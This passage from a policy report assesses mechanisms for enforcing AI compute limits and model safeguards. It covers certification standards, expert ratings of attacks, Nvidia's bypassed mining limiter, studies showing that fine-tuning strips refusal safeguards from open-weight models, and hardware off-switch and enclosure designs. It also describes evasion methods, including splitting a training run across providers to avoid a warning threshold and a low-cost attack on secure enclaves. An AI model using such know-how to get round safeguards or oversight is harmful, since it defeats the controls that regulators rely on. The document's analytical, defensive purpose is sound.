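FIPS 140-3 is the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, the components that store keys and use them to encrypt or sign. Many hardware enforcement designs need such a component to sign a compute total or check a licence. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) covers eleven areas, including physical security, software, authentication and self-tests, and defines four security levels. The physical requirements below come from Corsec's *FIPS 140-3* (levels 1 to 3) and AMD's *Physical Security* (levels 3 and 4).

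| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, in addition to level 1 |
| 3 | Tamper detection and response, with immediate erasure of unprotected keys and other secrets; individually identifiable seals; either built-in protection against abnormal operating conditions or rigorous testing under them |
| 4 | Detection and response across the entire enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal operating conditions, with testing alone no longer enough; protection against deliberately induced faults |

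Levels 3 and 4 also involve attacks that leave the casing intact, such as inferring a key from a chip's power use. A separate international standard, ISO/IEC 17825, sets the test metrics for these attacks, according to atsec (2019).

In the terms used for enforcement mechanisms, level 2 requires a module to be tamper-evident and level 3 requires it to be tamper-responsive. The levels do not measure effort. Every level 3 module must detect tampering and erase its keys, but some could take much more work to defeat than others. Common Criteria scores do measure effort, but a total of 25 indicates only that an attack is hard, not whether it would leave traces. A regulator who relies on inspections needs to know both how hard an attack is and whether it would leave traces.

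### What a certificate leaves out

A Common Criteria certificate covers a particular product in a stated configuration and environment, up to a claimed attack potential. The evaluation may include visits to the developer's sites to check how the developer protects the design and delivers the product. Evaluators largely ignore attacks above the claimed level. FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, which runs Sweden's certification scheme, explains that an evaluation for Basic resistance does not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. Evaluators have to report remaining weaknesses only if they fall in the next category up, Enhanced-Basic, so a report that lists no Moderate attacks is not evidence that none exist.

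The certificate may also rest on trust in administrators. According to a definition reprinted in Common Criteria's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), evaluations typically assume that administrators follow the product's security policies at all times. This assumption makes sense for a bank that buys equipment to protect itself. If the administrator works for the regulated company, the developer would have to write a different assumption into the security target, the document that defines what the laboratory evaluates.

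A FIPS 140-3 certificate covers the cryptographic module, which may be only part of the enforcement mechanism. If the compute counter sits outside the module, an attacker could feed in a false total and the module would sign it. Neither kind of certificate measures the effort needed to defeat 1,000 devices.

### Expert estimates of feasibility

Laboratory testing requires a finished product, and many enforcement mechanisms exist only as proposals. It also can't show whether a state could bribe an engineer. RAND's 2024 study of the theft of model weights relied on expert judgement for such questions. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories ranging from stolen passwords to extortion and military takeover. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that it had been used, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts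 reported cases that are not public.

Of the 32 experts, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were national security officials specialising in information security, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats.

RAND asked experts to rate how likely a single operation was to succeed, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility), for each vector and attacker tier. The experts were to assume that the target was an average technology company with ordinary security, plus any specific defence the vector was aimed at, such as physical hardware security. An attack counted as successful if it brought the attackers closer to the weights, even if they would need other methods to finish the theft. Each score also reflects whether attackers would accept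 the cost and risk, and describes the most capable attacker in the tier for that vector.

RAND showed the experts draft scores, revised them in response to comments and then held in-person workshops. Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the final scores as a rounded "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. RAND scored eight attack vectors as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5.

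These scores have several limitations. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong, so few people may have looked closely at a score that drew no objection. Each score also refers to a single operation. If one operation had a 10% chance of success, 20 independent operations would have an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). RAND adds that its assessments may underestimate the threat, because capable states probably use methods the experts have never heard of.

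The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks, but their views varied widely on physical access, supply chains and side channels, which are leaks of information through signals such as a device's emissions. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Enforcement mechanisms can face the attacks and attackers on which the experts agreed least, as when a state tampers with a hardened chip it holds. RAND's scores are a weaker guide to such cases than to a company defending its passwords against criminals.

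Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the method in 2026 to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. They identified 44 vectors, again in nine categories, by consulting experts, reviewing the literature and looking for gaps in the earlier framework. The list had to change because an insight can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, while weights are large files that a company can keep on a few servers.

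Under the 2026 framework, an organisation chooses an insight and an adversary, then looks up the protection it would probably need. A company might protect its weights at level 4 but its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. The design of an enforcement mechanism is also know-how that can leak. On Common Criteria's general scale, an attack that depends on critical design information scores 11 points for that factor, which would fall to zero if the design became public.

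### Fixed and marginal costs

A simple model separates the two costs that ENISA's total combines:

*total cost = F + n × c*

*F* is the fixed cost of developing the method, *c* is the marginal attack cost (the cost of defeating one more device) and *n* is the number of devices. As an invented example, suppose that an attacker can defeat a licence-gated chip in two ways. Finding and exploiting a software flaw costs $5 million, and defeating each further chip then costs almost nothing. A physical attack costs $2 million to develop, plus $20,000 per chip.

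| Devices | Software flaw | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | $2.02 million |
| 150 | $5 million | $5 million |
| 1,000 | $5 million | $22 million |
| 10,000 | $5 million | $202 million |

The physical attack is cheaper for fewer than 150 devices, and exploiting the software flaw is cheaper for more. An evaluator who compared only development costs would wrongly conclude that the physical attack is the greater danger to a large cluster.

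The $20,000 marginal cost includes failed attempts. It could arise if each attempt costs $7,500, three attempts in four succeed, and each failure destroys a $30,000 chip. The attempts then cost $10,000 per defeated chip ($7,500 ÷ 0.75), and the attacker loses one chip for every three defeated, which adds $10,000. If a better tamper response reduced the success rate to one in two, the marginal cost would rise to $45,000 and the attack on 10,000 chips would cost $452 million, so a defence that skilled attackers can sometimes beat may still protect a cap.

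The fixed cost is lower for a state that already maintains the tools, and patches can raise it over time. If the manufacturer closed each software flaw after three months and the chips had to accept the update, a year-long violation would take four flaws and cost $20 million in the invented example. The software route would then be cheaper only above 900 devices. If owners could refuse the update, one flaw would work for the whole year.

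The model leaves out some important effects. Technicians get faster with practice, so *c* may fall as *n* grows, but it may rise again if the attacker runs short of specialised equipment. The chance that someone notices the operation also tends to grow with the number of devices.

### One mechanism, two ratings

An attacker needs only one device to steal a key but may need thousands to lift a cap. In the hypothetical cluster of 10,000 accelerators, a secret run of 10²⁵ operations took 290 days on 1,000 of them. Suppose the manufacturer has closed every software flaw the attacker can find, leaving only the physical attack. Extracting one chip's key would then cost $2.02 million, which is within the $10 million ceiling of an OC4 operation, but defeating 1,000 chips would cost $22 million. Judged by budget alone, the mechanism withstands OC4 attackers who want to lift the cap but not those who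 want a key.

An assessment should give the mechanism two ratings and state the number of devices each is based on. A single average would be misleading, and using the lower rating for every purpose could lead a regulator to reject chips that are good enough to enforce a cap.

The two ratings are only separate if each chip has its own key. If all the chips accept commands signed with one shared secret, and an attacker can extract it from any chip, a $2.02 million attack on one accelerator gives the attacker control of the whole cluster. O'Donoghue raises this concern about smart cards. The rating therefore depends as much on how the manufacturer distributes keys as on how strong the casing is.

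### Ratings that age

One objection to all these methods is that a rating may stop being accurate once someone publishes or automates the attack. Suppose an attack first took an expert four months, with restricted information and specialised equipment. It would score 26 on Common Criteria's general scale, enough for High resistance. If someone then posted full instructions, a proficient person might repeat it in a week with the same equipment. The score would fall to 8, and the chip would fail at every level. In the cost model, publication reduces *F* to almost nothing for everyone else.

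Evaluators already allow for some of the ways attacks become easier. Under ENISA's rules, they may award points for the time and expertise that went into inventing a new type of attack only until a date set by the certification body. ENISA also classes focused ion beams, which are getting cheaper, as specialised rather than bespoke equipment, and tells evaluators that they may have to downgrade any bespoke machine that attackers can rent. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic for estimating how long a software attack takes.

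The usual reply is to re-evaluate periodically. A regulator could give each rating a date and an expiry, and order an early review whenever someone publishes a relevant attack. Standards bodies already revise their requirements. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) is the third edition of the standard that FIPS 140-3 refers to. Certificates under the previous US standard, FIPS 140-2, were on the validation programme's historical list as of 21 September 2026, according to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*. But a chip may become easy to attack long before anyone replaces the standard it was certified under, so the chip still needs to be retested even if old certificates are retired.

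Re-evaluation answers the objection only if the regulator can act on a lower rating. With a two-year review cycle and no early reviews, an attack published one month after a test could go unexamined for 23 months, while a run at the cap takes 29 days on the full cluster. The manufacturer can issue an update for a flaw in firmware, but a flaw in the circuits stays in the chip, so the regulator has to replace the chip, restrict where it can go or inspect it more often.

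## Software-only controls

A manufacturer can repair a software-only control quickly, but whoever holds the machine can often remove it just as quickly. Some of these controls are in drivers, firmware and cloud platforms, and others are safeguards trained into models whose weights are public.

### Drivers, firmware and cloud platforms

A control in a driver or firmware relies on the device rejecting any code the manufacturer has not signed. CNAS (2024) gives the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, which it calls highly reliable. This security module lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on iPhones and MacBooks.

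A signature proves who issued the code, but not that the code still enforces the rule. If the manufacturer signs a flawed version, every device of that model will accept it, and a later correction does not cancel the old signature. The owner can reinstall the flawed version unless the device rejects outdated code. Manufacturers can make it do so by storing the lowest acceptable version number in the chip, for example by permanently burning tiny fuses. However, an owner who benefits from the flaw will avoid any update that burns the fuses.

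In a cloud data centre, the provider has possession of the machines. To bill customers and detect fraud, providers already record which accelerators each customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the work takes. Ansari rates these records as deployable now. The customer cannot edit them but the provider can, so they are only as reliable as the provider. Ansari also suggests metering compute with the debugging counters already built into accelerators, as a near-term option for domestic regulation where providers cooperate, but considers them the weakest basis for a meter against a hostile operator.

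Even if providers are honest, a customer can split its work among several of them. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which each provider counts a customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of the regulatory threshold. On the accelerators in the earlier example, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. A customer who divided it equally among five providers would use about 1.4 million at each, or 20% of the total, so a warning set at 25% would not go off. Training across five providers is slower and harder to coordinate, but the providers would notice it only if they pooled their records.

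A working bypass spreads easily because every device of the same model runs the same code. Almost all the work goes into developing the bypass, and once someone has packaged it as a download, later users need little skill. The owner of 10,000 accelerators can install an altered driver on all of them with the same administrative tools used for ordinary updates.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia inadvertently ran a large public test of a software-only control in 2021 and 2022, when it tried to make its gaming cards less useful for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners were buying cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. They earned currency by having the cards repeat a calculation as fast as possible, at a speed known as the hash rate. On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced that the drivers of its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by around 50% (Wuebbling,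 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). The card went on sale on 25 February.

Tom's Hardware reported that an Nvidia spokesperson said on 19 February that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

The limiter lasted less than a month. Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that by 16 March Nvidia had released a driver for developers that lacked part of the limiter. The card's signature checks did not block it because it was a genuine Nvidia driver with a valid signature. The driver had no expiry date, and too many people had copies for Nvidia to recall it. The damage was partial because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some secondary checks still worked, such as one on the width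 of the card's connection to the computer.

Nvidia could repair the limiter only on cards it had not yet sold. RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May 2021 required a newer driver (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*). Smith guessed that Nvidia had burned fuses in the new chips so that they rejected old firmware, which let the newer firmware reject old drivers. Owners of earlier cards could keep using the leaked driver. In late May, Nvidia began shipping versions of the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 with the limiter, and their firmware also required a minimum driver version (AnandTech, *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*).

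The revised limiter held up better. In August 2021, the mining company NiceHash announced a way to recover 70% of the full hash rate, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). Other software evaded the limiter without disabling it, by using the remaining 30% of the card's capacity to mine a second currency. NiceHash announced a full bypass only on 7 May 2022, in a statement reproduced by The Cryptonomist. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* confirmed the bypass on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose hash rate rose from 77 million calculations a second to around 108 million. The bypass did not work on two newer models with a third version of the limiter, but NiceHash soon claimed to have unlocked 90% of their performance, as Tom's Hardware reported in *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for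 RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

By then the limiter was nearly obsolete. On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that does not use mining, according to Shacknews's *NVIDIA removes its Lite Hash Rate crypto limiter from RTX 30-series GPUs*. Nvidia dropped the limiter from its drivers the following month without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). In PC Gamer's test, reported in *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, the new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti's hash rate from 75 million to more than 103 million hashes per second.

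The revised limiter therefore kept most cards below full speed for about 12 of the 16 months in which it mattered. That was a partial success for a company that wanted to make its cards less attractive during a shortage. But a regulator who wants a permanent cap on training cannot expect the incentive to cheat to disappear, as it did here.

Miners also stood to make a lot of money by bypassing the limiter. Smith put the profit from an unlimited RTX 3060 at around $5 a day in March 2021. If the limiter halved that, a driver without it was worth about $25,000 a day to someone with 10,000 cards. Nvidia had signed both the accidentally leaked driver and the one that finally removed the limiter, so a stronger signature scheme would have stopped neither. Anyone who stole Nvidia's signing key could have produced the same kind of driver.

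The comparison with AI enforcement has limits. Nvidia sold the cards outright and had no inspectors, so a miner who bypassed the limiter had little to lose, whereas an AI company might lose its licences. NiceHash also wanted publicity, because its bypass attracted customers. An AI company that found a flaw in the driver of its own cluster would keep it secret. Knowledge of the flaw would then spread less widely, but the manufacturer might not learn of it for years, and until then would have no reason to fix it.

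### How to measure the durability of a trained-in safeguard

Evaluators measure how durable a trained-in safeguard is by how much fine-tuning (further training) an attacker needs to restore the blocked ability. They report the kind of data used, its amount in tokens (words or fragments of words), and the number of training steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights once.

The number of steps means little without the amount of data, because one step may process a handful of examples or thousands. Computation is a better common measure. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, where the parameters are the numbers that make up the weights:

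*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Fine-tuning a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single accelerator from the earlier example could do this in under nine hours.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as the ability returning. If the safeguard makes the model refuse dangerous requests, they can check whether it complies after the attack. If the safeguard removes knowledge, they can test the model on that knowledge before and after the attack. In both cases they should check that the model still works, since fine-tuning can damage it so badly that it agrees to every request but gives useless answers.

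A safeguard's test result depends on how hard the evaluator tries to break it. An attacker can choose the data, the learning rate and the parts of the model to change, and a safeguard that survives one combination may fail against another. Developers who test their own safeguard against only a few combinations will tend to overrate it.

### Results since 2024

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR, a method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model to withstand them. Qi and colleagues tested the durability of such safeguards the same year, and Che and colleagues ran further tampering tests in 2025. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that both groups found TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and harmed the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Che and colleagues got the best results from circuit breaking, which retrains a model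 so that dangerous requests disrupt its internal processing. But O'Brien and colleagues concluded from the literature that attackers could consistently undo existing methods within several hundred training steps or fewer.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, whereas outside testers found that the best defences withstood several hundred. Hossain and colleagues attribute this gap to the lack of a common test. Papers had used different attacks, assumptions and measures, so nobody could compare their results.

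With TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tried to create a common test of tamper resistance. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, using 40 settings for each attack, or 360 attempts per model. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They counted an attempt only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

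At least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on each of the 21 models. Five of these were versions of Meta's Llama 3 with added defences, including TAR and a form of circuit breaking. Hossain and colleagues tested the weights that the defences' developers had published. The score measures how harmful an answer looks, not whether it is correct, so 0.74 does not mean that the model gives real help to someone building a weapon. But refusal safeguards are meant to prevent such answers, and they failed to do so on all 21 models.

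O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering their training data. They removed documents about biology that could help with weapons, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A first filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set's documents. In the milder version, they did the same for the main training, but in the final stage they had a small language model review the flagged documents to keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

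The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times better than earlier methods, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. An attacker can easily remove a model's refusals when the knowledge behind them is still in the weights. With a filtered model, the attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

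Filtering has a serious gap, however, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with retrieval. The researchers also measured only proxy knowledge, using multiple-choice biology questions that are harmless in themselves.

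The test stopped at 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the number used in the original training, so it does not show how much additional training it would take to break the safeguard. By the same rule of thumb, training one of these models from scratch takes 2.3 × 10²² operations, which the hypothetical cluster of 10,000 accelerators could complete in about an hour and a half. A company with that cluster would not need to attack the safeguard, because it could train its own unfiltered model of that size. Retraining much larger models would take far more computation, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether filtering is equally durable in them.

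TamperBench does not settle the question either, because it concentrated on refusals and did not test the filtered models. Filtering is the most promising result so far for dangerous knowledge, but it still needs the kind of broad outside testing that undermined the earlier claims.

As with the mining limiter, the effort needed to remove a safeguard matters less once someone has done it. That person can publish the altered weights, and others only have to download them. The developer cannot patch copies that other people already have.

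### Controls on models in use

Many software controls operate when people use a finished model, for example by filtering its answers or limiting how many requests an account can make. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 such mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and finds that 15 of them rely on technology that major AI providers already use commercially. Most are software, but a few depend on hardware, such as attestation from a trusted execution environment (TEE).

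Ansari then rated each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, combining four roles with three levels of capability. The roles are the model's developer, the deployer that runs it, the user, and the fine-tuner who modifies it. Each rating is "adequate", "partial", "inadequate" or "not applicable". The table shows how many of the 20 mechanisms Ansari rated adequate against users and deployers.

| Adversary's capability | User | Deployer |
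|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High (state level) | 3 | 0 |

Against a state-level deployer, 17 of the 20 mechanisms are inadequate and the other three are only partially adequate, mainly because a state can run the model on its own computers, without the provider's filters, usage records and access rules. This result follows almost from the definition of the adversary, so the reason for it is more informative than the exact count. The reason applies only if the state has both the chips and a copy of the weights. A state that had to rent access from a foreign provider would be in a position closer to a user's.

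Two of the three partial ratings go to cryptographic mechanisms, TEE attestation and signed records of a model's calls to outside tools. A state cannot simply forge the signatures, but it might compromise the keys or the attestation system behind them. The third, for limits on the number of requests, looks generous. Ansari reasons that a state would still need a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale, but a state that wants a model for its own intelligence service may not need that scale.

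Fine-tuners can retrain a model so that it no longer triggers safeguards that depend on its own behaviour, but changing the weights does not alter a separate filter on the provider's computers or stop the provider from suspending an account. Safeguards outside the model therefore keep working after fine-tuning as long as someone other than the fine-tuner controls the platform, but they no longer apply once the weights are moved off it.

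These ratings are one author's judgement and do not come from attacks on working systems. When in doubt between two ratings, Ansari chose the more cautious one. Other conventions raised the ratings, because Ansari generally assumed the most protective design that any provider offers and rated some unfinished mechanisms as if they were already in providers' products.

A second rater independently rated the readiness of seven of the 20 mechanisms, but not their strength against adversaries. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.74 when larger disagreements counted more heavily and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only seven mechanisms.

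### Where software-only controls are enough

The strongest argument for software-only controls is that regulators can have them now. Ansari's earlier hardware taxonomy cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip compute meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. Regulators can also apply software controls to accelerators already in use, which they can't do with a new chip design. Software location checks appeal to regulators for the same reasons.

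The other advantage is that software controls can be patched, but the value of a patch depends on who installs it. A cloud provider can correct a filter for all its customers on the same day. Nvidia could not make owners of the first RTX 3060 cards give up the leaked driver, because mining did not require new features. AI developers have more reason to update, since new drivers may improve performance or support new software. A manufacturer could therefore include a corrected control in an update they want. This gives the manufacturer some influence over owners who depend on its code, but much less over a state that can write its own.

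Critics reply that software controls without hardware support are too easy to defeat. An essay from the think tank IFP argues that "numerous low-cost methods exist to tamper with" such controls. The essay argues for funding a hardware programme, so its author has a reason to stress the weakness. The mining limiter and the fine-tuning results support the claim where the adversary holds the device or the weights, but not where a customer can reach the software only through an honest provider.

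Zero-knowledge proofs are one kind of software that might escape the problem. They let an operator prove mathematically that it ran a stated computation without revealing the data or the model. Replacing the software would not help an operator cheat, because a false proof would fail the check. IFP says these proofs are still "egregiously expensive" for AI, and Ansari found no major provider that offers them. They also would not reveal a secret run on undeclared chips, because a proof covers only the computation that the operator declares.

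Software-only controls are therefore good enough against a cloud provider's customers, if the provider is honest and shares records with its competitors. They also work against ordinary users of a hosted model, though less well the more skilled those users are. In CNAS's terms, these are minimally adversarial settings.

Safeguards trained into a model give much less protection when its weights are public. They may stop a casual user who has neither the skill to fine-tune the model nor a copy that someone else has altered. Hossain and colleagues note that even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Filtering the training data makes dangerous knowledge harder for an amateur to obtain, but developers should not rely on it against a group that can collect the missing material.

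A company that owns its accelerators is harder to monitor, because a few trusted employees could alter a software counter. The counter alone therefore cannot establish how much computation the company used. It can still help to deter covert tampering, because a company that replaced a signed driver with a false one could hardly claim it was an accident. The regulator needs other evidence to catch the company, such as electricity bills, network records or a whistleblower. A software counter offers no protection against a state that runs its own cluster and does not mind being detected, because the state can delete the counter.

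## Hardware-gated controls

An operator cannot remove a hardware-gated control just by rewriting code. Two published designs put the component that gates the computation inside the chip or in a sealed case around it. A third relies on securing the building rather than the chip. None of the three exists as a finished product, so the most direct evidence of tamper resistance comes from the protected processors that manufacturers already sell. In October 2025, researchers broke the protections on those processors with less than $1,000 of equipment.

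### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, or "security blocks", across an AI accelerator. Each block controls a simple function that the chip cannot do without, such as an addition or a switch that routes data left or right. It works in five steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero, and its function stays off.
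2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip's owner passes the nonce to the authority that issues licences.
3. If the authority approves the use, it signs a licence that works only with that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built into the circuit.
5. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and at zero the function stops until a new licence arrives.

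The allowance has to run down because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. In this design, the chip eventually stops working unless it receives new licences. The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, with each block using two licences a day for five years, would need about 3.7 × 10¹³ licences. Nonces are 128 bits long, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

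Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of them. The main aim is to stop anyone, even a secret project with $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise, from running 10,000 or more chips without permission. The more ambitious aim is to withstand a state that holds the chips and openly tries to unlock them.

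An attacker here would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them, whereas a single flaw is usually enough to break into a system. Suppose an attacker must edit all 10,000 blocks with an ion beam, and one edit in a thousand ruins the chip. The chance of finishing a chip intact is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If only one edit in 10,000 ruined the chip, the chance would rise to 37%, but at a minute per edit, each chip would still take a week of continuous work. Petrie adds that the circuits on advanced chips are finer than the most common ion-beam tools can resolve.

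This arithmetic applies only to attacks that deal with the blocks one at a time. A logical flaw in the block's design would be present in all 10,000 copies, so a single method could defeat them all. A programmer might also find a way to run a workload on parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie proposes putting several independently designed kinds of block on each chip and auditing the layout, so that every data path passes through several blocks. Some kinds would work without random numbers or public-key cryptography, and one would use no cryptography at all, instead comparing each licence with a long secret that it shares with the authority. Petrie estimates that after five years of use, an attacker could guess a licence for this kind in about a year. That is weak protection by itself, but the attacker would have to defeat the other kinds as well.

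Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. Makers of smart cards and payment terminals have learned that protection against side channels, such as a chip's power use, takes space, power and design effort, and a block also needs circuits that detect voltage disturbances. The objection is weaker for the main design, in which the block stores only a public key. It has no secret to leak, so measuring its power use would not help anyone forge a licence. Variants that store a shared secret do need side-channel protection, and every kind of block has to withstand disturbances that could make a licence check pass by mistake.

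The chip area required is unlikely to rule the design out on its own. If the extra protection made each block ten times larger, 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of an H100, and 1,000 blocks would take up 0.5%. Judging whether such small circuits would withstand attacks by a determined laboratory is harder, because that requires a manufactured chip to attack.

A regulator who relied on these blocks would have to trust the chip's designer, the factory and whoever holds the licence-signing key, but not the owner, the firmware or the network that carries the licences.

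### A guarded enclosure around the accelerator

Security blocks can control whether a chip runs, but the published design does not check what it computes. The flexHEG design of Petrie and Aarne is meant to do both. In its most secure version, it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer or an installer seals the accelerator in an enclosure together with a guarantee processor, a small computer that outsiders can audit.
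2. All data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a component that the guarantee processor controls.
3. Before a job starts, the operator declares which accelerators will work together. The guarantee processors share encryption keys only with the declared partners, so an undeclared accelerator cannot read the traffic.
4. During the job, the guarantee processor compares the operator's account of the computation with the data it observes, and repeats a random sample of the calculations.
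5. If the job follows the rules, the guarantee processor signs a certificate that confirms this without revealing the model. If not, it can block the job.
6. Sensors in the enclosure monitor for intrusion. If they detect any, the device erases its keys or disables the accelerator permanently.

Because the guarantee processor checks the data from outside, the regulator does not have to trust the accelerator. The third step also reduces the danger that a few altered devices could secretly join two clusters, since those devices would lack the keys. However, in the version that Petrie and Aarne describe, a compromised device could still use the keys it already holds to read or forge messages from its declared partners.

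Where the guarantee processor sits affects how much computing power it needs and how secure it is. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would take computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's capacity. Encrypting its fast links to neighbouring accelerators would take about 3%, and encrypting its slower connection to the wider network about 0.5%. They favour the network card, which other companies could replace without the chip designer's help. However, a component on a separate card is easier to disconnect or feed false data than one inside the chip.

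The right response to tampering depends on what the attacker wants. Erasing keys protects secrets, but an owner who only wants to train a model may not need those secrets after bypassing the guarantee processor. To deter that owner, the device has to make the accelerator useless. Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that overload the chip, one-time switches that permanently change its circuits, or a reactive material that burns it. Installers could add the capacitors to existing accelerators, but the switches would have to be part of the chip's design.

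Designers can also derive the device's key from the electrical properties of the enclosure, so that breaking the enclosure destroys the key without a battery. Reading such a key may take seconds, whereas an active sensor can respond in milliseconds. A worse problem, if the key is used only to unlock the accelerator's firmware, is that one employee of the manufacturer could leak an unlocked copy that works on every device.

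Enclosures of this type exist for small cryptographic modules. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four products held the highest FIPS 140 rating, all sold by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM module. Petrie and Aarne still think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. They could not estimate the cost per device, which a regulator would need to judge whether a state could defeat 1,000 devices.

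It is also unclear whether such an enclosure can fit around an AI accelerator, because accelerators produce so much heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. An enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. A larger one would have to let air or liquid through its walls without letting in an attacker's tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest two ideas for engineers to test: filling air openings with a metal foam that blocks any straight path, or circulating liquid in a closed loop that releases its heat at the wall.

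Putting more accelerators in one enclosure creates a conflict between maintenance and security. Ideally, nobody would open an enclosure after sealing it, but replacing a failed accelerator requires opening it. If each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with eight accelerators has a 66% chance of getting through the year without a failure (0.95⁸). With 72 accelerators, as in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, the chance falls to 2.5%. Spare accelerators in the enclosure would help, and they are easier to use in the NVL72, where every accelerator connects through central switches, than in Google's grid layouts.

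Large enclosures also reduce the attacker's work. To free 1,000 accelerators, an attacker would have to defeat 1,000 single-chip enclosures but only 14 sealed racks. However, large enclosures are easier to fit to existing equipment, so regulators could have them before single-chip enclosures.

Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend starting with tamper evidence. They estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to accelerators would take two to ten person-years, and that the full flexHEG project, including this work, would cost $10 million to $100 million. The project might deploy a version in two to four years if that version were easy to integrate. If it had to wait for new chip designs, they expect it would be 3.7 to 7.9 years before protected accelerators replaced unprotected ones in frontier AI development.

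### The protected processors on sale today

Regulators could use trusted execution environments (TEEs) much sooner, because many servers already have them. The main products are Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's Confidential Compute. Wombatech (2025) reports that all of them come with assurances that nobody can view or alter the protected data, even if an attacker takes over the kernel, the core of the server's operating system.

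Three physical attacks in autumn 2025 cast doubt on those assurances. Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published the most serious, *TEE.fail*, in October.

- **Access:** The attacker needs to reach the inside of the server and control its kernel. They place a small device between a memory chip and its slot, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), which puts the duration of the attack at three minutes.
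- **Cost:** The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device consists of ordinary electronics costing under $1,000. Earlier estimates for such equipment had been around $170,000.
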